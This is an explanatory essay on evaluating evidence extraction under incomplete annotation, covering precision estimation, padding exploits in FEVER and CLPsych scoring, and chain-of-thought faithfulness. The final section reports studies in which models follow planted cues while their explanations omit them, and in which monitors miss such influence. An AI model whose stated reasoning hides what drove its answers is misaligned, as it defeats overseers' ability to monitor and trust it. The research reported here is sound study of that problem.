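| BiLSTM | 50.2 / 46.7 / 48.4 | 66.6 / 22.8 / 33.9 | 75% |
| GAIN | 60.0 / 56.8 / 58.3 | 81.1 / 28.1 / 41.8 | 74% |
| ATLOP | 66.3 / 59.1 / 62.5 | 90.3 / 29.5 / 44.5 | 73% |
| SSAN | 63.1 / 61.3 / 62.2 | 84.5 / 30.1 / 44.4 | 75% |
| DocuNet | 66.9 / 59.9 / 63.2 | 89.1 / 29.3 / 44.1 | 75% |

If the original marks had been a random sample, ATLOP's recall would have been about the same on both sets, and its measured precision would have been about 33%. Instead, its recall was twice as high against the original marks, which omitted only about a quarter of its correct extractions. Huang and colleagues attribute the low true recall to training. The models were trained on other DocRED articles with the same gaps, where every unmarked relation counted as a negative example, so they learned to skip the kinds of relation that annotators skip.

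All five models were trained on the same marks, which probably explains why *c<sub>s</sub>* hardly differs between them and why their order barely changed. DocuNet fell from first to third on F1, but after relabelling the top three were within half a point of each other. A system that had never trained on these marks, such as a language model given only instructions, could well have a lower *c<sub>s</sub>*. The original marks would then understate its recall relative to the other models, even if it found more relations.

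Scores rise when models are also retrained on fuller marks. In *Revisiting DocRED*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2022) added missing relations to 4,053 of the articles, and models trained and tested on the revised data scored around 13 F1 points higher. When Huang and colleagues changed only the test marks, F1 fell by roughly 15 to 19 points. The models had apparently been capable of finding many more relations, but incomplete training marks had trained them not to, and incomplete test marks had hidden these misses.

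### Why the marks do not reveal the label frequency

Under random marking, an evaluator could recover true precision by dividing the measured precision by *c*, but the marks alone do not determine *c*. Ten marks in an 80-sentence document could mean that there are 10 evidence sentences and the annotators found them all, or that there are 20 and they marked half. Bekker and Davis note that a missing label can result from either a small share of positives or a low label frequency.

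The marks do set some limits. True precision can't exceed 1, so under random marking *c* can't be lower than the highest measured precision of any system, apart from sampling noise. Given System A's measured precision of 0.42, the document could have anywhere from 10 to 24 evidence sentences, and A's true precision could be anywhere from 0.42 to 1.

Narrowing this down takes further assumptions. The strongest one that Bekker and Davis list is that positive and negative items never look alike, which would mean that any unmarked sentence resembling the marked ones must be evidence. A weaker assumption is that there is an "anchor set", a recognizable group of items that are all positive. The share of this group that is marked then gives an estimate of *c*. The weakest assumption, "irreducibility", is that no portion of the negative items has the same mix of features as the positives. If some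 portion does, a statistical method can't distinguish it from unmarked evidence and will overestimate how much evidence there is.

These assumptions are hard to defend for evidence in text. For example, a trial report might state its main result in four sentences, and an annotator who stopped after the abstract would have marked only one of them. Using those four sentences as the anchor set would give an estimate of 0.25 for *c*, but there is no reason to think that this value holds for other kinds of evidence. Lookalikes are also common, since a sentence reporting a different outcome of the same trial can have almost the same wording.

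Information from outside the marks is usually safer. *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2015) points out that insurance records don't identify everyone with diabetes, but that the medical literature gives its incidence. No such figure exists for evidence in documents, so someone would have to annotate part of the dataset exhaustively, as DeYoung and colleagues did for ERASER.

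### Estimating precision anyway

Once there is an estimate of how much evidence the unmarked sentences contain, precision follows from quantities that the evaluator can see. Let α be the share of unmarked sentences that are evidence, and let *q* be the share of unmarked sentences that the system extracted. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive the formula

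$$P_{\text{unmarked}} = \frac{\alpha R}{q}$$

If the system finds unmarked evidence as often as marked evidence, α*R* is the share of unmarked sentences that are both evidence and extracted. Dividing by *q* gives the share of unmatched extractions that are correct. In the invented document, 10 of the 70 unmarked sentences are evidence, so α = 1/7. System A has a recall of 0.5 and extracted 7 of the 70 unmarked sentences, so *q* = 0.1 and the formula gives 0.71, or 5 out of 7. Adding the 5 extractions that matched a mark gives 10 correct out of 12, the true precision of 0.83. For System B, the formula gives 7 out of 17, and adding the 7 matches gives 14 out of 24, or 0.58.

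Jain and colleagues don't need to add the matches back, because they assume that the unlabelled items are a separate sample from the whole population. In a single document, the annotators have taken their marks out of the same pool, which leaves less evidence among the unmarked sentences. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, give the conversion, where π is the share of evidence in the document as a whole:

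$$\alpha = \frac{(1-c)\,\pi}{1-c\,\pi}$$

With π = 0.25 and *c* = 0.5, α is 0.143. An evaluator who used 0.25 instead would estimate that 72% of B's unmatched extractions were correct, when the true figure is 41%. For A, the estimate would be 125%, which is impossible. Wang and colleagues found that comparisons of learning algorithms often overlook this difference, which puts algorithms designed for separate samples at a disadvantage.

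Claesen and colleagues use a different method for systems that give every item a score. They rank the items by score and count everything above a chosen cutoff as extracted. They then use the proportion of marked evidence that falls above the cutoff to estimate the proportion of unmarked evidence that does. If 70% of the marked evidence is above the cutoff, then about 70% of the unmarked evidence should be too, and the remaining unmarked items above the cutoff are false positives. By this estimate, 7 of System B's 17 unmatched extractions are correct and 10 are wrong.

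The estimate is also uncertain because it relies on only 10 marked sentences. B found 7 of them, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 0.9 for the proportion it finds. Across that interval, between 4 and 9 of the unmatched extractions would be correct, so B's precision could be between 0.46 and 0.67, even if α were known exactly.

Errors in α matter at least as much. The estimated precision of the unmatched extractions is proportional to α, so if the estimate of α is 20% too high, the precision estimate is too. Claesen and colleagues tested their method on 40,000 fully labelled items, half of them positive, by revealing the labels of a random 5% of the positives. Their bounds came close to the true curves when they used the correct α, but they warn that precision estimates are of limited use when α is only roughly known.

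Jain and colleagues ran a broader test on 12 datasets and concluded that corrected scores were uniformly more accurate than uncorrected ones, but their detailed results include an exception. They report the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive item above a random negative one. On a banking dataset where all the marks were correct, the uncorrected AUC was off by 0.042 on average. The correction uses both α and the share of marks that are correct. Using the true values reduced the error to 0.007, but using estimates raised it to 0.088 or 0.115, depending on the method. The estimated difference between the two shares was off by 0.24 on average, when the true difference was about 0.90. Jain and colleagues recommend reporting both corrected and uncorrected scores, which seems wise given this result.

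In both tests, the researchers chose the marks at random, so the results show that the formulas work when the assumption holds, but not that it holds for human annotators. Claesen and colleagues acknowledge that biased labelling violates the assumption. Wrong marks, like those in the Kentucky pathology reports, are also a problem, because each one that a system rightly ignores counts as a miss. Jain and colleagues extend their formulas to handle wrong marks, but the evaluator must then also know what share of the marks is correct.

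Someone who only wants to rank systems may not need α. Wang and colleagues prove that, under random marking, treating every unmarked item as negative does not change how systems rank on expected AUC. Claesen and colleagues seem to contradict this with an example in which the ranking of two models reverses. The first model scores 72.5% and the second 73.2% if there are no hidden positives, but the first scores 75.5% and the second 74.7% if 10% of the unlabelled items are positive. According to the conversion formula in Jain and colleagues, the second model should stay ahead, with 75.8% against 75.0%.

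The discrepancy may arise because Claesen and colleagues cap the number of hidden positives wherever a model has ranked too few unlabelled items high enough to accommodate them. If the cap was needed, that would suggest that the known positives were not a random sample, or that 10% was too high. In any case, AUC requires a score for every sentence and doesn't show how many of the extracted sentences are wrong.

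A recent chemistry application shows how much an estimated precision can depend on choices made beforehand. Park and Walsh (2026), in *Learning the Chronology of Materials Discovery for Synthesizability Prediction*, trained a model called ChronoSyn to predict which chemical compositions people could make in a laboratory. Compositions that chemists have already reported are the positives, and all others are unlabelled. To estimate precision, they used the formula from Jain and colleagues with α = 0.081, a value from an earlier study. They also set the cutoff so that the model accepted the top 8.1% of the unlabelled compositions. This makes *q* equal to α, so the two cancel and the estimated precision equals the recall, adding no information. Both are 52.4% on the smaller of their two datasets.

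The earlier study had estimated α for a much larger pool of compositions. Park and Walsh argue that the smaller pool probably contains a higher share of undiscovered positives, which would make their estimate conservative. They also checked that ChronoSyn beat the alternatives over a wide range of α values, which supports the ranking but doesn't establish its precision.

A harder problem is that the formula treats the reported materials as a random sample of everything chemists could make. Park and Walsh assume that discovery is not random, and they train ChronoSyn on the order in which chemists reported materials. The model may have become better at recognizing the kinds of material chemists tend to investigate, which would raise its measured recall without improving its recall on other materials. Park and Walsh acknowledge that it may favour areas that have historically attracted attention.

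They also ran a test that does not involve α. They trained ChronoSyn only on materials reported up to 2018 and had it rank later discoveries together with still-unreported compositions. Seven of its top 100 were later discoveries, compared with three for a version trained without the dates and about three expected by chance. These numbers are small, and 7% is only a lower bound on the share of the 100 that chemists could make, because nobody knows how many of the other 93 could also be made.

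## How do benchmarks score misses, and how can that score be gamed?

Several benchmarks avoid estimating precision by leaving it out of their main score. The simplest way is to report only recall of the marked items.

Extracting more sentences never lowers a system's recall. In the invented 80-sentence document, System B has a measured recall of 0.70, while a system that extracts all 80 sentences has a measured recall of 1.0. That system's true recall is also 1.0, so complete annotation would not expose this way of gaming the score. But only 20 of the 80 sentences are evidence, so its true precision is 0.25, and anyone checking the answer has to read the whole document.

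### One complete set of evidence

FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, uses a different rule. It contains 185,445 claims, which systems check against the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. A system labels each claim as supported, refuted or undecidable from Wikipedia, and for the first two labels it must also submit sentences as evidence. For example, the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA needs two sentences, one placing the riots in Los Angeles County and one giving the county's rank. Together they form an evidence set. A claim can have several sets, any one of which is enough. The system earns the point if its label is right and its submission contains at least one complete set, with no credit for a partial set.

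This makes sense for claims with a lot of redundant evidence. To check the annotations in *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had experts search all of Wikipedia for every sentence that could support or refute a sample of the claims. The regular annotators had found 72% of this evidence. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, one expert added 34 sentences, most of them film listings. Against a list like that, a system that submitted one clear sentence would have a recall of about 3%, even though that sentence is enough to support the claim.

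Surplus sentences do not affect the FEVER score, only precision, which the scoring program reports for diagnosis. Thorne and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence annotations could not be complete and recommended having people judge the apparent false positives later. Only a cap on the number of sentences prevents a system from submitting everything. *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (2018) gives the cap as five sentences per claim.

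The results of the first FEVER competition, which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, report for 23 teams, show how little precision mattered:

| Rank and team | Evidence precision (%) | Evidence recall (%) | Evidence F1 (%) | Correct labels (%) | FEVER score (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. UNC-NLP | 42.3 | 70.9 | 53.0 | 68.2 | 64.2 |
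| 2. UCL Machine Reading Group | 22.2 | 82.8 | 35.0 | 67.6 | 62.5 |
| 3. Athene UKP TU Darmstadt | 23.6 | 85.2 | 37.0 | 65.5 | 61.6 |
| 4. Papelo | 92.2 | 50.0 | 64.9 | 61.1 | 57.4 |
| 18. Withdrawn | 23.8 | 86.1 | 37.2 | 33.3 | 28.7 |

The teams in second and third place had a precision of just over 20%, about what a system would get if it always submitted five sentences and one of them matched. Papelo had by far the best evidence F1 but came fourth, partly because its labels were less accurate. Being selective didn't improve its score either, because once it had chosen a label, it could have filled its remaining places with its next-best guesses without lowering its score.

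Requiring a correct label limits how much a system can gain by padding. The team in 18th place had the highest recall, but only a third of its labels were right, the share it would get by giving every claim the same label. However, a system could still exploit the rule by calling every claim undecidable and extracting no evidence. Undecidable claims make up a third of the test set and need no evidence, so this system would have scored 33.3%, ahead of eight of the teams.

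### Two reasons for favouring recall

*FEVEROUS* (2021), a later fact-checking dataset in which table cells can also be evidence, keeps the rule that one complete set of evidence is enough. It leaves out precision on the grounds that the annotations are unlikely to be exhaustive, so measuring precision would penalize correct evidence that nobody had marked. This argument doesn't imply that false positives are harmless, and it would no longer apply if someone judged every extraction.

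One can also argue that misses do more harm than false positives. That depends on what people use the evidence for, and it could be true even if the annotation were complete. Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*. Their tool, Argus, helps programmers understand why someone changed a piece of software. It searches sources such as commit messages, issue reports and code reviews for sentences that give the goal of the change, the need for it or the alternatives considered, and then summarizes those sentences. If the search misses a sentence, the summary can't include it, whereas a reader can disregard an irrelevant one.

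Sun and colleagues therefore use F2, the weighted F score from earlier with β = 2. In terms of counts, it is

$$F_2 = \frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP + 4\,FN + FP}$$

so each miss adds as much to the denominator as four false positives. On 50 code changes, Argus assigned 164 labels correctly, missed 12 and added 155 that the annotators had not assigned. Its precision was 51.4% and its recall 93.2%, which gives an F2 of 80.2%. F1 would have been 66.3%.

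F2 limits padding well when evidence is rare. Only 176 of the 6,840 possible labels in this test were correct, so a tool that assigned all 6,840 would have an F2 of about 12%. But in the 80-sentence document, where a quarter of the sentences are evidence, extracting every sentence gives a true F2 of 0.63, compared with 0.54 for System A, even though 10 of A's 12 extractions are correct.

Sun and colleagues consider low precision harmful. While developing Argus, they found that the tool had wrongly labelled a sentence as describing an alternative, and its summary then included an alternative for a change where the annotators had found none. In the final test, Argus labelled 52 sentences as alternatives, and 44 of those labels were wrong according to the annotators. A programmer can ignore irrelevant sentences more easily when the tool quotes them than when it works them into a summary.

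### Credit for similar text

The CLPsych 2024 shared task, a competition at a workshop on language technology and clinical psychology, gives partial credit when a system highlights text that resembles a passage marked by annotators. *Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task* (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the data as 162 posts by 125 people on a Reddit forum about suicide. Experts had already rated each person's risk as low, moderate or severe. Systems had to highlight the phrases that supported the rating, and two graduate students in clinical psychology marked the reference phrases.

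The organizers compared highlights using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are from a language model's representations of their words. Let *E* be the marked highlights for one person and *H* the extracted ones. Then

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\max_{h \in H} R_{\text{BERT}}(e,h), \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\max_{e \in E} P_{\text{BERT}}(e,h)$$

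Recall matches each marked highlight to the extracted highlight that covers it best, then averages these scores. Precision matches each extracted highlight to the marked one that fits it best. Partial matches earn credit, so a system doesn't fail for including two extra words. But the maximum in the recall formula can't fall when *H* grows, so there is still an incentive to extract more.

The precision formula did little to counter it. Precision varied only between 0.888 and 0.917 across the 15 teams, so recall decided the ranking. The range was presumably this narrow because BERTScore gives fairly high similarity scores to most pairs of sentences from such posts.

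The winning entry, described in *Integrating Supervised Extractive and Generative Language Models for Suicide Risk Evidence Summarization* (Tanaka and Fukazawa, 2024), took advantage of this. Tanaka and Fukazawa submitted two versions. One highlighted only the sentences that a classifier had identified as expressing suicide risk. The other added the sentences with the most negative tone, up to a total of 300 words, and used a language model to add more if room remained. The extra text raised recall from 0.912 to 0.944 and lowered precision from 0.919 to 0.906. F1, which combines the two, rose from about 0.915 to 0.924. Yet they found no relation between how negative a highlight was and how well it matched the marks, so much of the added text was probably padding.

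Repeating the same evidence also raised scores. Sandu, Mihailescu and Nisioi (2024), in *Cheap Ways of Extracting Clinical Markers from Texts*, ran a language model eight times on each post. They normally deleted any highlight that was part of a longer one. When they kept these duplicates, recall rose from 0.935 to 0.941 and precision from 0.905 to 0.907. Submitting a passage at several lengths makes it more likely that one version is close to what the annotator marked. Because precision is an average over highlights, repeating a good one can raise it. The gains are tiny, but the gain in recall is larger than the 0.004 gap between the second- and third-ranked teams. Sandu and colleagues point out that the repeated highlights could slow down an expert looking for signs of risk.

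### Does a length penalty solve the problem?

Chim and colleagues also reported a weighted recall, which multiplies each person's recall by

$$w = \min\left(1,\ \frac{n_{\text{marked}}}{n_{\text{extracted}}}\right)$$

where the two *n*'s are the total lengths of the marked and extracted highlights in tokens. A system that extracts twice as much text as the annotators marked has its recall halved.

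Weighted recall can separate systems that have the same plain recall. The teams MHNLP and UZH_CLyp both had a recall of 0.910, but MHNLP's weighted recall was 0.197 and UZH_CLyp's was 0.742. MHNLP's highlights must typically have been four or five times as long as the marked ones. Tanaka and Fukazawa's winning entry would have come 13th by weighted recall. The penalty also applied to duplicates. When Sandu and colleagues kept theirs, their weighted recall fell from 0.553 to 0.398.

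The difficulty is what else the penalty affects. Suppose a system either matches a token exactly or doesn't, and extracts nothing twice. If *m* of its tokens match marked ones, its recall is *m*/*n*<sub>marked</sub>. When it extracts more than the annotators marked, the penalty turns this into

$$\frac{m}{n_{\text{marked}}} \times \frac{n_{\text{marked}}}{n_{\text{extracted}}} = \frac{m}{n_{\text{extracted}}}$$

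which is the measured precision. Weighted recall is then simply the lower of measured recall and measured precision, so it penalizes unmarked evidence just as measured precision does. With sentences of equal length, the 80-sentence document gives these results:

| Sentences extracted | Measured recall | Weighted recall | True recall | True precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| System A (12) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
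| System B (24) | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| The whole document (80) | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| All the evidence and nothing else (20) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only the marked evidence (10) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The length penalty stops systems from gaining by extracting the whole document. But a perfect system scores 0.50, half the score of one that reproduces the annotators' marks and misses the other 10 evidence sentences. A system that replaced those 10 with irrelevant sentences would also score 0.50, because the penalty depends only on length.

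A length penalty is therefore a fair response to padding only if the annotators marked roughly the right amount. The two CLPsych annotators agreed closely, with an F1 of 0.96 under a lenient matching rule on 13 posts that both labelled. But they had first discussed their disagreements in training meetings, and the organizers stopped the training once both captured the most important phrases, so they could agree closely and still leave the same minor phrases unmarked.

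Duplicates are easier to handle because nobody has to judge whether they are evidence. The organizers could have merged overlapping highlights before scoring, which would have removed the advantage without penalizing anyone for finding unmarked evidence.

Someone would have to read other long extractions to assess them. *Psychological Assessments with Large Language Models* (Blanco-Cuaresma, 2024) describes an entry that came 10th on recall and would have come third on weighted recall. It suggests manually comparing the entry's highlights with the reference highlights to understand the discrepancy and justify choosing one metric over the other. Blanco-Cuaresma couldn't do this because the organizers had not released the reference highlights. According to *A Baseline for Self-state Identification and Classification in Mental Health Data* (2025), the 2025 edition still used a recall-oriented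 main score, with weighted recall second.

### Misses that may be harmless

If misses are the more serious error, a model that overlooks marked evidence should give more wrong answers. Elbakian and Carton (2025) tested this in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both since superseded. They took 300 items from each of five datasets. MultiRC and Evidence Inference are also in ERASER; the others were SciFact (scientific claims), HealthFC (health claims) and WikiAttack (personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions). They gave each model a few worked examples and had it quote the evidence in a document and then choose a label.

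On Evidence Inference, GPT-4's average recall was 0.62 when its label was right and 0.33 when its label was wrong. On SciFact, recall was almost the same (0.77 and 0.75), but precision fell from 0.84 to 0.12. Part of that fall is probably due to the scoring, since some SciFact claims have no evidence in the document and any extraction for them counts as wrong. Still, scoring only recall on SciFact would have barely distinguished the right answers from the wrong ones.

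Elbakian and Carton then asked whether the models had needed the evidence they missed. For each item with low recall, they deleted the marked evidence from the document and had the model label the document again. If the model still answered correctly, they inferred that the document contained other viable evidence. The table gives the share of low-recall items for which this happened.

| Dataset | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
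|---|---:|---:|
| Evidence Inference | 38 of 50 (76%) | 49 of 62 (79%) |
| HealthFC | 103 of 150 (69%) | 153 of 211 (73%) |
| MultiRC | 56 of 87 (64%) | 77 of 112 (69%) |
| SciFact | 35 of 67 (52%) | 37 of 76 (49%) |
| WikiAttack | 5 of 15 (33%) | 14 of 28 (50%) |

Together, these make up about two-thirds of the 858 low-recall cases. In most of the others, the model gave the right label once the researchers supplied the marked evidence. These were real misses, because the model could have used the evidence but had failed to find it.

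The estimate that two-thirds of misses are harmless is probably too high, because a model can also be right by luck. MultiRC has two labels, so guessing is right half the time. If GPT-4 guessed whenever it had no other evidence, a success rate of 64% would mean that other evidence existed in only about 29% of cases. For Evidence Inference, which has three labels, the same calculation gives other evidence in 64% of cases. A model might also know the answer from its training, which seems especially likely for health claims.

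Elbakian and Carton conclude that models mostly miss marked evidence when other evidence is available. Their figures support the weaker claim that many misses did not matter, but don't show that redundancy caused the misses. With the marked evidence deleted, GPT-4 was right on 66% of all MultiRC items and Gemini on 67%, about the same as on the items where they had missed it (the low-recall items). On Evidence Inference, GPT-4 was right on 72% of all items and 76% of low-recall items, and Gemini on 70% and 79%. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small and comes from a reduced sample. GPT-4 had produced no valid quotation for 40% of the Evidence Inference items, and Gemini for 25%.

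The result for Evidence Inference is still plausible, given how often trial reports repeat their main finding. Under FEVER's rule, quoting any one of the repeated passages would be enough if the annotators had listed each as a separate set, but FEVER's annotators often missed valid sets. After the competition, volunteers from the teams and three organizers judged some of the evidence that systems had submitted for 618 claims that at least one system had got wrong. Thorne and colleagues report that they found 308 new evidence sets for claims already labelled as supported or refuted, 280 of them single sentences. The sample favoured claims that many systems had got wrong, so the rate of missing sets is probably lower across the whole test set. Still, a system that had submitted one of those sentences with the right label, but no listed set, had received no credit even though its answer was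 correct and its evidence was valid.

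## Does the same problem arise when a model explains its own reasoning?

Nobody can mark a model's reasons the way annotators mark evidence, so researchers supply a reason themselves by adding a cue that pushes the model toward a particular answer. They then measure how much more often the model gives that answer and check whether its explanation mentions the cue.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, ran this test on 2,116 multiple-choice questions. The cue was a sentence attributing a wrong answer to a domain expert. It made three small open-weight models choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked afterwards why they chose their answers, two of the models attributed them to the cue in less than 2% of cases and the third in 6.4%.

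These omissions are misses, because the cue clearly changed many of the answers. But if an explanation says that the model chose X because of a date in the question, the test can't check this claim, since the researchers changed only the cue. The asymmetry is much the same as with annotated evidence, with the cue as the marked passage and the rest of the input as unmarked text.

### Counting the omissions

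A model sometimes gives the cued answer for other reasons, so a good explanation won't mention the cue every time. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, estimate how often it should. They study chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the rate of the cued answer with the cue, and *p*<sub>0</sub> the rate without it. Let *m* be the share of explanations that give the cue as a reason, among runs with the cue that produced the cued answer. Then

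$$\text{effect} = p_1 - p_0, \qquad R = \frac{\max(0,\ p_1-p_0)}{p_1}, \qquad \text{score} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{m}{R}\right)$$

*R* is a lower bound on the share of cued answers that the cue influenced. Suppose the rates are 0.60 with the cue and 0.20 without it. Out of 100 runs with the cue, 60 produce the cued answer, and the model could have reached about 20 of those without it. The cue must have influenced at least the other 40, so *R* is 40/60, or 0.67. If 6 of the 60 explanations mention the cue, *m* is 0.10 and the score is 0.15.

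The true share can be higher than *R*. Bürger and colleagues imagine a model that relies on a certain laboratory value whenever a patient's record includes it, and then always diagnoses correctly. Without the value, the model still gets half the diagnoses right from other evidence. *R* is then 0.5, although the value influenced every answer. If half the explanations mentioned the value, the model would score a perfect 1 even though the other half left it out.

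The method applies only to many runs taken together. It can't show which 40 of the 60 answers the cue influenced, because a model samples its words at random and might have given a different answer anyway. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, since even an irrelevant change to the prompt can change the text the model generates. Bürger and colleagues point out that comparing each run with its own run without the cue could even give opposite labels to two runs with identical reasoning.

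They also have to assume that a factor with a noticeable effect is one of the main reasons for an answer. No explanation can list every influence, and a factor might have a measurable effect only because it changes the answer in close cases. They therefore ignore effects of 8 percentage points or less, which makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, show that the score can be too high for another reason. They ask how often explanations mention the cue in the cases where it changed the answer, and prove that this rate lies between two limits:

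$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{m+R-1}{R}\right) \ \le\ \text{detection rate} \ \le\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{m}{R}\right)$$

Bürger and colleagues use the upper limit of the detection rate as their score. In the worked case, the 6 mentions could all belong to the 40 answers that depended on the cue or all to the 20 that didn't, so the detection rate is between 0 and 0.15. If 40 explanations mentioned the cue, the score would be 1, but 20 of those mentions could accompany answers that the model would have given anyway, in which case the explanations would have missed half of the answers that depended on the cue.

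This target is narrower than influence in general. If a model follows a hint in 80% of runs, but would have reached the same answer without it in a quarter of those, the hint changes the answer in only 60% of runs.

The choice of limit can change a conclusion. Fu and colleagues trained models to be more open about cues. After one kind of training, a small model's score on logic questions rose by 12.5 points with the upper limit but fell by 6.2 points with the lower one. Averaged over all 12 tasks, however, their models' scores rose in almost every case with either limit.

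### A medical example

Bürger and colleagues applied their score to ordinary facts in patient records as well as to planted hints. In one task, Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, had to choose among 10 thyroid conditions using 22 facts about each patient. The researchers removed one fact at a time and sampled thousands of responses with and without it. A second model then judged whether the reasoning had used the fact, and merely repeating it from the record did not count.

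The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct responses, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never gave either as a factor, so both scores were close to zero. These percentages are averages over only the patients for whom removing the fact lowered the rate of correct answers by more than 8 points, so the influence across all patients could be much smaller.

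The result also holds for cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without reasoning first, which suggests that it did not settle on a diagnosis at once and make up the reasoning afterwards. The researchers also took reasoning that the model had written without the fact and added the fact only after the model had settled on an answer. Doing so produced only 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore seems to have come through the written reasoning, even though the reasoning did not acknowledge it.

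### Can a mention be a false positive?

The score penalizes only omissions. A chain of thought that described all 22 facts as influential would score 1, just as extracting a whole document gives perfect recall. Bürger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, who introduced the capped score, guard against it by also measuring how often explanations correctly leave the cue out. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, use this combined measure, and Fu and colleagues give the formula:

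$$\text{combined score} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{m}{R}\right) \times \sqrt{TNR_{\text{cue}} \times TNR_{\text{no cue}}}$$

The two true-negative rates measure how often the model's explanation doesn't credit the cue. *TNR*<sub>cue</sub> covers runs where the cue was present but the model gave an answer other than the cued one, and *TNR*<sub>no cue</sub> covers runs without the cue. A model that credits the cue whenever it is present has a *TNR*<sub>cue</sub> of 0, so its combined score is 0.

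Bürger and colleagues agree that such a term would stop a model from naming everything. They leave it out because it requires runs in which the factor definitely had no influence, and they argue that intervention tests rarely provide them:

- When the factor is present and the model gives the target answer, the factor may have influenced any of the responses.
- When the factor is present and the model gives another answer, the factor may have pushed it toward that one. A patient's sex could lead the model to a different diagnosis, for example. The exception is a special case in which evaluators can rule this out.
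- When the factor is absent, it can't have had any influence, but the check is too easy. A monitor (a model that reads the reasoning) could pass just by looking for the fact in the text, since the reasoning won't restate something that was never in the prompt.

Eftekharizadeh's results show why the second group is awkward. Qwen3-8B's explanations mentioned the expert in 16.7% of cases where the model resisted the cue, but in only 3.1% of cases where it followed the cue. Many of these mentions were apparently disagreements with the expert, and calling them false positives would be odd if the model had considered the expert's view and rejected it. A carefully worded monitor might not flag them. The other two models showed no such pattern.

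Fu and colleagues drop *TNR*<sub>no cue</sub> because it hardly varied between their models. They keep *TNR*<sub>cue</sub>, but point out that it leaves out the cued answers that the model would have given anyway (the 20 runs in the worked case).

Other researchers use different formulas. MonitorBench, a benchmark for chains of thought, uses the capped score alone, and *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) follows it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) multiplies the hit rate by a true-negative rate. The table applies three of these formulas to the worked case, assuming that no explanation mentions the cue when it is absent.

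| How often explanations credit the cue when it is present | Capped score alone | Capped score × *TNR*<sub>cue</sub> | Combined score of Guan and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| For 6 of the 60 cued answers and 2 of the 40 others | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| In every run | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| In a random two-thirds of runs | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

Leaving out true negatives does little to weaken the medical result, because naming too many factors can only raise the capped score, and the scores for sex and thyroxine were near zero. The omission matters more for ranking or training models, because a high score could come from honest explanations or from ones that name factors indiscriminately. For those purposes, I think an imperfect true-negative rate is better than none.

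It offers limited protection, though. In the last row of the table, the mentions are unrelated to the model's answer, yet the combined score is 0.58. Weak cues make this worse. If the cue raises the answer rate only from 0.40 to 0.50, *R* is 0.2, and explanations that mention the cue in a random fifth of runs score 0.89.

All these scores also concern a single factor, so none of them penalizes an explanation that mentions the expert's influence but adds five invented reasons.

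### Brief and exhaustive explanations

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, counted both kinds of error by testing many small changes instead of one strong cue. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed and whether its new explanation contained the inserted word. They did this 20,000 times for each of three datasets of commonsense and language questions and compared 75 models.

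In one example, a text describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the model must decide whether it follows that the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B was almost certain that the text didn't settle the question. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", the model became 94% confident that he was outdoors. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not the word "greyish".

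An earlier measure, the Counterfactual Test, is the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention. This is a form of recall, so a model can score 100% by repeating the whole question. Siegel and colleagues call a metric α-gameable if a model can score α even when its mentions are statistically independent of which words mattered. By this definition, the Counterfactual Test is 1-gameable.

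Their fix is to compare how often explanations mention words that changed the answer (the true-positive rate, *TPR*) with how often they mention words that didn't (the false-positive rate, *FPR*). The first version of this idea, the Correlational Counterfactual Test or CCT, correlates mentions with the change in the model's probabilities. Many commercial models don't reveal those probabilities, so Siegel and colleagues propose phi-CCT, which only needs to know whether the answer changed. Across their experiments, it accounts for 92% of the variation in CCT, compared with 9% for the Counterfactual Test. If *k* is the number of words that changed the answer divided by the number that didn't, then

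$$\text{phi-CCT} = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(TPR-FPR)}{\sqrt{(k\,TPR+FPR)\,\big(k(1-TPR)+1-FPR\big)}}$$

Repeating the question makes *TPR* and *FPR* equal, so it earns nothing. The two gameability results for CCT and phi-CCT are both 0.

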